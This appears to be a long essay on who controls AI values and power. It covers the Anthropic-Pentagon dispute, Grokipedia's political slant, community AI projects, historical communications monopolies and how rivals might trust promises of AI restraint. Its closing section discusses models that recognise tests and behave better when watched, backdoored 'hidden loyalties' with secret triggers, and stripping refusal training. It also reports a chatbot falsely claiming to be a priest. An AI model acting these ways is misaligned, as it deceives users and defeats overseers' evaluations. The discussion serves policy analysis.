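In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made two demands in one paragraph of a Department of War (2026) memo (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). The first concerned models' opinions and barred the military from using models with ideological "tuning" that made them less truthful. The second concerned who decides what a model may do. It required the military to use models free of company policies that might limit lawful military uses, and gave it 180 days to make its AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

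Anthropic's Claude had been in military use since 2024, but the company ruled out using it for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic set these limits in its contracts and through safeguards built into the models.

Dario Amodei gave his reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He thought fully autonomous weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence, but that current models weren't reliable enough to run them. He accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

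Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, DW reported. In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, he objected to letting "ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, put the case better, arguing in an institute statement that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations."

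The two sides said they wanted much the same limits for now. They disagreed about whether elected officials or the developer should set them, and about whether existing law gave enough protection.

On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth called the company a supply chain risk, a label that Amodei said no American company had received before. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

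Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because the government was relying on two different laws. The courts disagreed:

- In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that officials wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising the government, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that she permanently barred the government from enforcing them.
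- In Washington, the federal appeals court refused in April to suspend a narrower designation and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority thought that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, replied that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions."

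On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, both rulings stand, so the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of the purchases that the narrower law covers but can't enforce the wider bans.

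Anthropic still hadn't given up its limits, but the Pentagon had little need for it to. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight leading AI companies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A large customer can leave a supplier whose values it dislikes if other suppliers will sell to it. Lin objected to the further step of punishing Anthropic.

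At a hearing in July, the government's lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't assess them as it would a piece of hardware. Beijing could make the same argument about American models, because a foreign government has even less chance than the Pentagon of finding out what an American company has put into them.

The lawsuits also let people outside the dispute present their views in court. Catholic theologians, retired officers, civil liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google all filed briefs in Washington supporting Anthropic.

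### Grok and Grokipedia

Elon Musk, who had accused OpenAI of training ChatGPT to be politically correct, could build a rival without persuading a government. He founded xAI in 2023 and released the chatbot Grok that November as a truth-seeking alternative. In January 2026, xAI counted about 600 million monthly users across Grok and Musk's social network X, but this is a poor measure of Grok's use because most of those people may only use X.

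Grok shows that an owner can shift a model's politics but may not get the politics he wanted. Soon after Grok's release, the researcher David Rozado gave it political questionnaires and found that it leaned left, much like ChatGPT. Musk promised to make it more neutral. In July 2025, after xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, it praised Hitler in public posts, and the company apologised. That September, the New York Times published a test of successive versions on 41 political questions. By July, Grok's answers had moved right on more than half of the questions but left on about a third, mostly on social issues.

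Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's model writes, is easier to study because its articles are public. It opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, when the English Wikipedia had around seven million. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians. A classifier estimated the probabilities that each sentence's author supports conservatives and supports liberals. A biography's lean is the average difference between these two probabilities across its sentences.

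Nine in ten biographies of Republicans leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, but only about half of those of Democrats did. For example, Wikipedia reports neutrally that Ohio's governor signed an abortion ban, while Grokipedia introduces him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate".

Koch and Posztos explain the difference between the parties by ideology. For the 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, they used a score based on voting records, *x*, which runs from roughly −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). The shift from Wikipedia to Grokipedia is about

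0.067 + 0.227*x*.

| Politician's voting score | Predicted shift | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.069 | Left |
| −0.3 | −0.001 | Almost none |
| 0 | +0.067 | Right |
| +0.3 | +0.135 | Right |
| +0.6 | +0.203 | Right |

They conclude that Grokipedia stretches the political spectrum and doesn't favour a party. I would put more weight on the 0.067.

Compared with Wikipedia, Grokipedia shifts a politician in the exact middle to the right by about as much as it shifts a strong liberal to the left, so it does more than exaggerate existing leanings. It may still be the fairer of the two, since the comparison can't show whether Wikipedia's placement was accurate. The classifier also can't distinguish an author who supports a politician's views from one who only describes them.

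Musk doesn't seem to have used the encyclopedia to help his own candidates. Republicans in races where his political fund spent at least $100,000 had an average shift of 0.172, compared with 0.156 for Republicans in similarly contested races. That difference could easily be due to chance, though the sample of 58 is too small to rule out modest favouritism.

Other researchers have found Grokipedia to the right of Wikipedia. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, review earlier work that found both encyclopedias mostly framed topics from the left, though Grokipedia did so somewhat less. Grokipedia also cited poorer sources, particularly on political and controversial subjects.

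Grokipedia's readers can't do much about its slant. Koch and Posztos cite an investigation in Lawfare which found that the site stopped reviewing users' suggested edits around April 2026. AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March, so its slant can reach people who would never choose to read it.

### Earlier breakaways from Wikipedia

Groups have been leaving Wikipedia almost since it began. In February 2002, Spanish volunteers copied its articles to a university server in Seville and started the Enciclopedia Libre, partly because one of Wikipedia's founders had suggested that the site might carry advertising. The new encyclopedia was larger than the Spanish Wikipedia for a time but later fell far behind. The volunteers still got much of what they wanted, because Wikipedia ruled out advertising soon after they left. This fits Hirschman's view that a threat to leave can strengthen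 a complaint.

Conservapedia had less effect. Andrew Schlafly, an American lawyer and conservative activist, founded it in 2006 because he thought Wikipedia was biased against Christianity and the United States. It attracted committed editors and much mockery. But it remained tiny next to Wikipedia, whose editors had no reason to make concessions to it.

Both projects needed volunteers, and each departing volunteer was a loss to Wikipedia. Grokipedia instead needs computing power and an owner willing to pay for it. A very small faction can therefore produce a very large encyclopedia, but without a crowd of editors to revise it. Koch and Posztos cite earlier research showing that Wikipedia articles become less biased as more people revise them. A breakaway with one author lacks that check, and conservatives who dislike what Grok writes about them have no more say than they had before.

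### A Māori broadcaster and a Catholic chatbot

A community with little money can build a single-purpose tool. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, had decades of recordings of native speakers and wanted software to transcribe them. In 2018 it held a competition in which about 2,500 people recorded themselves reading Māori phrases. According to *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (Hao, 2022), the competition produced 310 hours of labelled speech in ten days, enough to train a first speech recognition model that was 86% accurate.

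Companies then wanted the recordings, but Te Hiku refused to sell them. Within living memory, New Zealand schools had punished children for speaking Māori, and Te Hiku's leaders didn't want foreign firms to sell the language back to their grandchildren. They wrote a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, that requires anyone using the data to respect Māori values, keep to what the speakers agreed to, and pass the benefits back to Māori.

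The refusal has protected Te Hiku's own archive, but it hasn't kept other Māori speech out of AI training. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recognition model it released in 2022, on 1,381 hours of Māori audio, several times what Te Hiku had gathered in its competition. Te Hiku objected that it didn't know where the audio came from or whether the speakers had agreed. A small community can hold back its best data, but it can't stop developers from collecting whatever is already on the internet. Te Hiku also relies on others for most of what it needs besides data, including the Nvidia hardware and software it uses to train its models.

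Religious communities have an easier task in one respect, because many already have an agreed body of texts. In 2023 the technology company Longbeard launched Magisterium AI, which searches a library of Catholic documents and cites them in its answers. It isn't an official Church product, but Catholics can check its references. Longbeard has also worked on a small Catholic language model, Ephrem, so that it can rely less on general-purpose models.

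Even well-meaning developers who share a community's beliefs can build a model that misrepresents those beliefs. In April 2024, the American organisation Catholic Answers introduced a chatbot called Father Justin, which told users that it was a real priest and that they could baptise a baby in Gatorade. Within days, Catholic Answers renamed the chatbot Justin and removed the clerical collar from its avatar.

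These projects give people an alternative to a dominant system for particular jobs, but they don't replace it. A Māori speaker who transcribes an interview with Te Hiku's software may well ask an American chatbot to summarise the transcript.

### When exclusion turns into rebellion

All of these groups live in countries where they can complain, sue or build their own tools. Research on ethnic groups and governments provides the best evidence about what people do when they are shut out of something they can't avoid.

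In *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (2010), Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min examined which ethnic groups started armed conflicts with their government, counting conflicts that killed at least 25 people in a year. Their dataset covers politically relevant ethnic groups around the world from 1946 to 2005, including groups defined by language, religion or race. Country experts judged each group's access to central government in each period. Some groups ruled alone or shared power, while others had only regional autonomy, had no power at all, or faced active discrimination.

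The more completely a group was excluded, the more likely it was to rebel. Three other things raised the risk:

- The group was large compared with those in power, which gave it more people to recruit.
- It had recently lost power.
- It had fought the government before.

A recent loss of power matters because the group is likely to have a fresh grievance and the means to act on it. Iraq's Sunni Arabs, for example, dominated the state until the American invasion of 2003, then lost their positions in the army and government within months. Many of the insurgents who fought the new order had military training.

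Exclusion might partly be a result of conflict, because a government may shut out a group it already expects to rebel. Wucherpfennig, Hunziker and Cederman (2016) tested this in *Who Inherits the State?*, using differences between British and French colonial rule that influenced which groups held power at independence, and still found that exclusion made conflict more likely. But even in the original data, most excluded groups didn't rebel in any given year.

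### What would make an AI matter as much as a government

A government can take an excluded group's land, deny it jobs and imprison its leaders, whereas people irritated by a chatbot's opinions can close it. These users also tend to be scattered, while an ethnic group often has its own territory, leaders and networks, which help it organise a revolt. Rebels who win can take over the state or secede from it, but people who attacked an AI company would not gain its model or a say in the next one.

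American conservatives and progressives are even less like the excluded groups that Cederman and colleagues studied. Each can expect to govern again and has allies among the owners of AI companies.

The difference would shrink if the government acted through the AI. Suppose it used one system to decide who received welfare, where children went to school and whom the police searched, and the system applied the majority's values to everyone. A minority couldn't avoid that system by using another chatbot. If the AI had also replaced judges, teachers and officials from that minority, the group would have recently lost power, one of the conditions that made rebellion more likely.

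Disputes over schooling show how much a group's response to imposed values depends on whether it can opt out. In 1974, South Africa's apartheid government ordered black secondary schools to teach half their subjects in Afrikaans, which many pupils saw as their oppressors' language. Their parents had no vote in national elections. In June 1976, thousands of pupils marched in Soweto, the police opened fire, and an uprising spread across the country in which hundreds of people died. Amish parents in Wisconsin also thought compulsory schooling would teach their children the wrong values, but they went to court, and in 1972 the US Supreme Court allowed them to take their children out after eighth grade. The comparison is loose, because the Amish are pacifists and South Africa's black majority had far worse grievances than a language rule. But the Afrikaans order was dangerous because it came on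 top of exclusion from nearly everything else, and an AI's values could likewise set off unrest in a group that is already excluded.

An AI that made a group angrier could also make it less able to rebel. The surveillance that Amodei described would help a government find the organisers of a revolt before it began. A group's size would then matter less than it did between 1946 and 2005, because a large group that can't meet in secret is hard to mobilise. A lack of violence would therefore be poor evidence that such a group had accepted the system.

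## Would a share of control or a promise of restraint satisfy rivals?

The owner of a dominant system can try to win other groups' consent without giving the system up, by opening it to them, letting them help run it, or promising not to use it against them. Governments opened up radio and shared control of communications satellites in the twentieth century. Nobody has yet made a convincing promise of restraint about AI, though strategists have begun to work out what one would require.

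### Marconi and the duty to exchange messages

Around 1900, Guglielmo Marconi's British company was building coastal radio stations in all the main seafaring countries. Its operators normally refused messages from ships that used another manufacturer's equipment, so a ship with a competitor's set had few stations to talk to. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) quotes an American officer's report that the Germans were "wild over the Marconi monopoly". The officer expected the monopoly to be worse than Britain's hold on undersea telegraph cables.

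In 1902 a Marconi station refused to take a message from Prince Henry of Prussia, the Kaiser's brother, who was sailing home from America on a ship with German radio equipment. Howeth places the station at Nantucket, while Waterbury (1903), in *The International Preliminary Conference to Formulate Regulations Governing Wireless Telegraphy*, places it near the Isle of Wight. Germany responded by inviting other governments to a conference in Berlin (voice, in Hirschman's terms). In 1903 Siemens and AEG also founded a German radio company, Telefunken, on the Kaiser's advice (exit), according to the Science Museum Group's *Telefunken 1903*.

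According to Waterbury, an American delegate to the 1903 conference, Marconi's defenders said the company had won its lead fairly and shouldn't have to carry messages from inferior equipment. Its critics replied that it had refused to test its sets alongside anyone else's and wanted a monopoly of both the service and the equipment. Germany, France, Austria, Hungary, Russia and the United States voted against the Marconi policy. Italy supported the company, with which it had a 14-year contract, and Britain reserved its decision but signed the minority report.

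Twenty-seven countries met in Berlin in 1906 and agreed that coastal stations and ships must exchange messages with each other, whatever equipment they used. The British delegation hinted that it would have to leave, because the rule would break its government's contract with Marconi. The conference kept Britain in by letting any government exempt some stations, as long as others in the same area served everyone. Eighteen countries declared they wouldn't use the exemption. Twenty-one agreed that ships must also exchange messages with one another, but Britain and Italy did not.

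Under the treaty, which Howeth reprints, a system could be unable to communicate with others only because of its technology, not because of a device added to keep competitors out. The treaty also left naval and military stations almost entirely free. They had to give priority to distress calls and avoid interfering with other stations, but they didn't have to serve anyone else.

These rules met the main commercial complaint, but Marconi lost out. Its American company told the US Senate in 1908 that the treaty would take its property for other people's use. Howeth describes how the Senate shelved the treaty, even though American delegates had done more than anyone to secure the duty to exchange messages. The United States did not ratify it until 1912. At a conference in London that year, soon after the *Titanic* sank, the Marconi company announced that it had dropped its old policy.

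Germany still feared British control, and Britain did cut Germany's undersea cables at the start of the First World War. From 1916, the German government paid for a plan to build its own world wireless network, with large stations in Mexico, South America, China and the Dutch East Indies, according to *How Not to Build a World Wireless Network* (2019). American officials came to distrust British control too, and in 1919 they pressed Marconi to sell its American business to General Electric, which used it to create RCA.

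A similar rule for AI might require the owner of a dominant system to let other companies' models and agents work with it. That would help a Brazilian software company, but it wouldn't reassure a government that expected to lose access to the system during a war.

### Intelsat and Intersputnik

In 1964, the United States founded Intelsat with a group of mostly Western countries to share the first global communications satellite system, though it could have kept the system for itself. Members owned the satellites jointly and held votes roughly in proportion to their expected use of the system. The American company Comsat started with 61% of the votes and managed the network, while Western European countries had 30.5% between them.

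Comsat couldn't decide important matters alone, because a proposal needed the largest member's share of the votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points, or 73.5% at the start. Without Western Europe, Comsat and all the other members had only 69.5%, so the Europeans could block an important decision if they voted together. Comsat could block any decision by itself. Under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the governing board, and an international staff gradually took over the management.

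Intelsat suited countries that had no rockets and could not have built a satellite network themselves. It also suited the United States, which got a worldwide system quickly and shared the cost with partners. More than 140 countries had joined by the time Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

Western Europe was less content. American firms won most of the manufacturing contracts. When France and Germany built their own Symphonie satellites, the United States would launch them only if they didn't compete commercially with Intelsat. This strengthened the case for a European rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. European governments had votes in Intelsat but still chose to build their own rocket, because those votes gave them no control over American launches.

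The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat until 1991. Votes in Intelsat depended on international telephone traffic, and the Soviet Union had so little that it would have had fewer votes than some medium-sized Western countries. In 1971 it and eight allies agreed to set up Intersputnik, which gave each country one vote. But Intersputnik relied on Soviet satellites, so members such as Mongolia had an equal vote without equal control. In the same year, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to run their crisis hotline through both Intelsat and a Soviet satellite system, which let them cooperate on avoiding nuclear war without either joining the other's organisation.

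### A jointly governed AI project

In 2025 the research organisation Forethought proposed an "Intelsat for AGI". It argued that AGI, like satellites, would have mainly commercial uses, whereas people who want an international AI project usually model it on the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN. Intelsat showed that countries could build a valuable technology together under American leadership and that both the United States and its allies could gain from it.

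Such a project could answer the complaint allies made in June 2026, when Washington cut them off from Anthropic's best models without consulting them. It would do less for China, which, like the Soviet Union before it, would have to choose between a minor share and a rival organisation.

*Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation*, an online essay, calls for a shared programme under multilateral oversight that every side can verify. It argues that governments may recognise only in hindsight when AI became decisive, so each has a motive to attack early. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* also builds on plans for central international control, but keeps MAIM's threat of sabotage.

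In the earlier worked example, a rival would wait if it could count on 35% of the future. A 35% vote in a joint project would give it that share only if the host country kept to the rules after the AI was finished. If the data centres and staff were all in Texas, the US government could take them over. Partners' votes would be more secure if some of the chips were on their own territory, or if the model could run only with cryptographic keys that several governments held. Even these safeguards would fail if the host had secretly kept an unlocked copy.

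The partners would also have to agree on what the AI should value. Intelsat never faced this problem, since satellites relay signals regardless of their content. If the partners decided on a model specification by weighted vote, a minority could have a seat on the board and still end up with an AI that taught values the minority rejected.

### What a promise of restraint has to overcome

A leader might keep sole control and promise not to abuse it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it easily could. They call such an attack on a country's survival "trampling". They claim only that restraint deserves comparison with other strategies, not that it is the best one. They think it would serve American interests, because a preventive war would be terrible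 for the United States even if it won.

Two difficulties make the promise hard to believe:

- The power shift problem is that a penalty that matters today may mean little to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. Good behaviour by a government that needs allies also says little about what it would do without needing them.
- The type shift problem is that intentions change. Voters can choose a more aggressive president, and a moderate one may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach.

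Rivals have already seen American intentions change under a new president, who abandoned the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018.

Patell and Guest include a simple formula for how much risk of such a change a rival can accept. Let *c* be the cost to the rival of a preventive war, *V* its loss if the leader tramples it, and *p* the chance that a restrained leader turns aggressive. Waiting is better than fighting as long as

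*pV* ≤ *c*, or *p* ≤ *c*/*V*.

If a rival would lose 10 from war and 100 from being trampled, it should attack once it thinks the chance of a change is above 10%. This calculation assumes that the leader will certainly gain the power to trample it.

### Four kinds of costly signal

Anyone can claim good intentions, so international relations scholars look for costly signals, actions that show intentions because someone with other intentions would lose too much by taking them. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of signal.

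| Signal | When the leader pays | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making models follow their specifications |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | A permanent budget for the same research |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost if it keeps the promise | AI chips placed under another country's control |

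Sunk and instalment costs are nearly useless for proving restraint. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 10, and that dominance would be worth 50 to an aggressive American government but nothing extra to a restrained one. The restrained government would pay up to 10 to avoid the war. The aggressive one would pay up to 60, because peace would spare it the war and let it gain dominance. An aggressive government would therefore spend any sum that a restrained one would spend to prove itself.

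Tying hands could work if the penalty for breaking the promise were at least 50, because even an aggressive government would then keep it. Both kinds of government would make the promise, so the rival would not learn which kind it faced, but it would no longer need to know.

It is hard to find a penalty large enough to make a dominant state keep a promise of restraint. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving Beijing, particularly if the United States gained from it. Other countries usually refuse to deal again with a state that broke its word, but a dominant state could ignore that. Patell and Guest think losing a good reputation would still matter to an American government, which might rather be admired than rule as a tyrant, but they doubt that this would be enough.

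With reducible costs, a government backs its promise of restraint with property instead of reputation. In one version, the United States would put many of its AI chips in a country it didn't control but keep using them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The deposit wouldn't need a return date, and leaving one out would prevent an aggressive government from waiting to get its property back before attacking.

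The deposit of chips would have to be worth more than dominance, and AI might make chips so plentiful that losing them hardly mattered. A dominant country might also take them back by force, although it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time. A country outside the agreement might destroy the deposit, as Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf suggest.

### Removing the ability to attack

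A foreclosure guarantee is a step that makes it impossible, or very difficult, for the leader to trample others. For example, the leader could build AI that lacks dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons, or AI that has them but refuses to use them for an attack, even if its own government orders one.

Nobody can reliably guarantee that an AI will respect other states' sovereignty. Users keep finding ways round models' refusals. An AI that helps with chemistry or engineering may also produce discoveries that soldiers can turn into weapons without its help. It could also help build a successor without its limits. Patell and Guest suggest that each system might assist only with successors that carry the same guarantee, but they note that this would make mistakes much harder to correct. The same method would also let a government build something much worse than respect for sovereignty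 into every future AI.

They also discuss weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks, an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The owner of such a weapon might fake an attack to unlock it, and an enemy might hide a real one to keep it locked. A simpler rule, such as disabling a missile that enters another country's airspace, would be easier to build and agree on, because the missile would only have to detect its own location.

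Another possibility is an automatic punishment if the leader strikes first, such as cutting power to its military data centres. The closest precedent is the "snapback" in the 2015 Iran agreement, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Britain, France and Germany triggered it in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions, so even an automatic penalty depended on governments willing to enforce it.

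Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits today, and they aren't sure that it should.

### Sovereignty in the model specification

A more modest step is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications of American AI models. The United States accepted this principle in the UN Charter. Patell and Guest think the clause would be a useful signal even if Americans could bypass it fairly easily. They would strengthen it with rules for government use, including a public process for changing the specification, audits whenever someone removed the safeguard, and strict limits on who could use the altered model.

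Delaney proposed a similar ban on helping to overthrow foreign governments. The ban faces technical problems and political resistance. The US administration punished Anthropic for limiting the military's use of its models, so it would probably not accept limits designed to reassure China.

Congress could make a sudden attack harder by insisting on a say before any first strike, but much would depend on the details. A 2014 bill required consultation before combat that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted more than a week or that the president expected to last that long. A similar rule might not cover an attack by AI weapons, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours. Presidents also have wide freedom over covert action, which they can sometimes disclose to only eight members of Congress.

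Some of these measures could backfire. If the Pentagon announced new oversight for secret weapons that AI had helped to design, Beijing might conclude that such weapons were nearly ready.

### Why uncertainty makes reassurance easier

All of this is hardest if rivals are sure that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it against them. Patell and Guest think real governments will be much less sure. They may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to gain one, or that the United States would want to use it against them.

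These doubts multiply. Keep the earlier numbers, in which the rival attacks only if the overall chance of being trampled is above 10%:

| Chance that a decisive advantage is possible | Chance that the US gets it, if possible | Highest chance of American aggression the rival can accept |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 100% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 25% | 40% | 100% |

In the third row, measures that lowered China's estimate of the chance of American aggression from 50% to 35% would be enough to prevent an attack, but the same measures would fail in the first row. In the last row, China would wait even if it were certain of American aggression. If a rival expects to catch up within a few years, the promise of restraint would also only have to last until then.

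Doubt helps only when rivals can see the project. If they suspect the leader is hiding one, they are more likely to attack, as in the earlier example.

Rivals may not doubt the capabilities of American AI for long. As AI improves, a rival government could move quickly from the third row of the table towards the first, where modest measures no longer work. The best time to offer reassurance is therefore before rivals feel much need for it, but few politicians will think it worth the concessions then.

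### RAND's proposals for getting through the transition

Mazarr also recommends restraint, but while Patell and Guest want the United States to promise not to use its AI to trample China, he wants both countries to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He accepts that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough, and sees them as a base for further steps, such as cooperation against terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons.

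His strategy, "Resilient Equilibrium", has three other parts. The United States would improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing so that it didn't fall decisively behind, and make its society much harder to damage. The last part matters most, because a country confident of surviving a rival's breakthrough has less reason to panic about it. Mazarr argues that peace in the Cold War depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, and he wants the same assurance with AI.

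Frelinger and Mueller likewise draw on the steps that made the nuclear rivalry more stable. Under their "rideout" strategy, the United States would protect its AI industry, prepare to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled forces, and keep its options open however the technology developed. The strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it.

These plans need less trust than Patell and Guest's, because a government can harden its own data centres without believing anything its rival says. But they are riskier if Mazarr is wrong to expect gradual progress in AI. After a sudden advance, resilience might not protect the weaker side, which would again depend on the leader's intentions. The plans also offer little to countries that can't afford these defences.

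Protective measures can also look like preparation for an attack. If the United States hardened its data centres while promising restraint, China might notice the hardening more than the promise. The fear of an attack would be smaller if both countries took the same steps and explained them in advance.

### Could a rival check a model's values?

Suppose the United States built an AI that respected other countries' sovereignty. China would still want to know that the model behaved as promised, that the US government used that model and not an altered copy, and that there was no system elsewhere that was more dangerous.

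The obvious way to check a promise of restraint is to ask the model to help with an attack and see whether it refuses, but this test has become less convincing as models have improved. By late 2026, company and government testers had found that leading models often recognise when they are being evaluated, and that some behave better when they do. A refusal in a test might therefore be weak evidence that the model would refuse in a real war. Developers can look for signs that a model has recognised a test in its written reasoning, but that reasoning doesn't always show what led to an answer.

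A hidden loyalty would be harder to find than an ordinary fault. Someone could train a model to reveal its loyalty to one government or person only after a particular signal. If the signal were five words in a set order, chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10²⁰ possibilities, and testing them all at a million a second would take about three million years. Inspectors don't have to rely on guessing, because researchers have learned to detect some hidden behaviours inside a model, but they have no method that can prove a model has none.

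Access makes a large difference to whether outsiders can find a hidden goal in a model. Anthropic researchers once gave a model such a goal and asked several teams to find it. Teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only question it did not. A foreign government would normally only be able to question the model. The United States could let Chinese inspectors see the weights, but that might amount to giving China the model.

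Even a thorough inspection would cover only one version of the model. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the weights and check later that the file hadn't changed, but they would also need to know that the military was running that file. As Patell and Guest note, anyone with the weights can cheaply undo the training that makes a model refuse requests. The owner could show inspectors a well-behaved model and use an altered copy the same day.

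Proving that no secret system exists is harder still. Brundage suggests that inspectors would have to account for most of the country's advanced chips, and the owner would have to let them into places it would rather keep private. Special hardware might one day confirm what a chip had run without exposing the model, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop.

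A promise to carry out coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would be even harder to check than a promise to respect sovereignty. Inspectors can recognise a violation of sovereignty, but nobody knows in advance what humanity's extrapolated wishes would be, so a surprising answer could be either correct or fraudulent.

Physical limits are easier to verify than values. Inspectors can count chips in a building, watch who enters it, and test whether another country can switch off the power. A rival would therefore have more reason to trust an arrangement that left other governments in control of some of the leader's computing power than to trust a clause in a model specification. The leader would also have more reason to refuse such an arrangement, because those governments could use the chips to pressure it over trade, territory or anything else.
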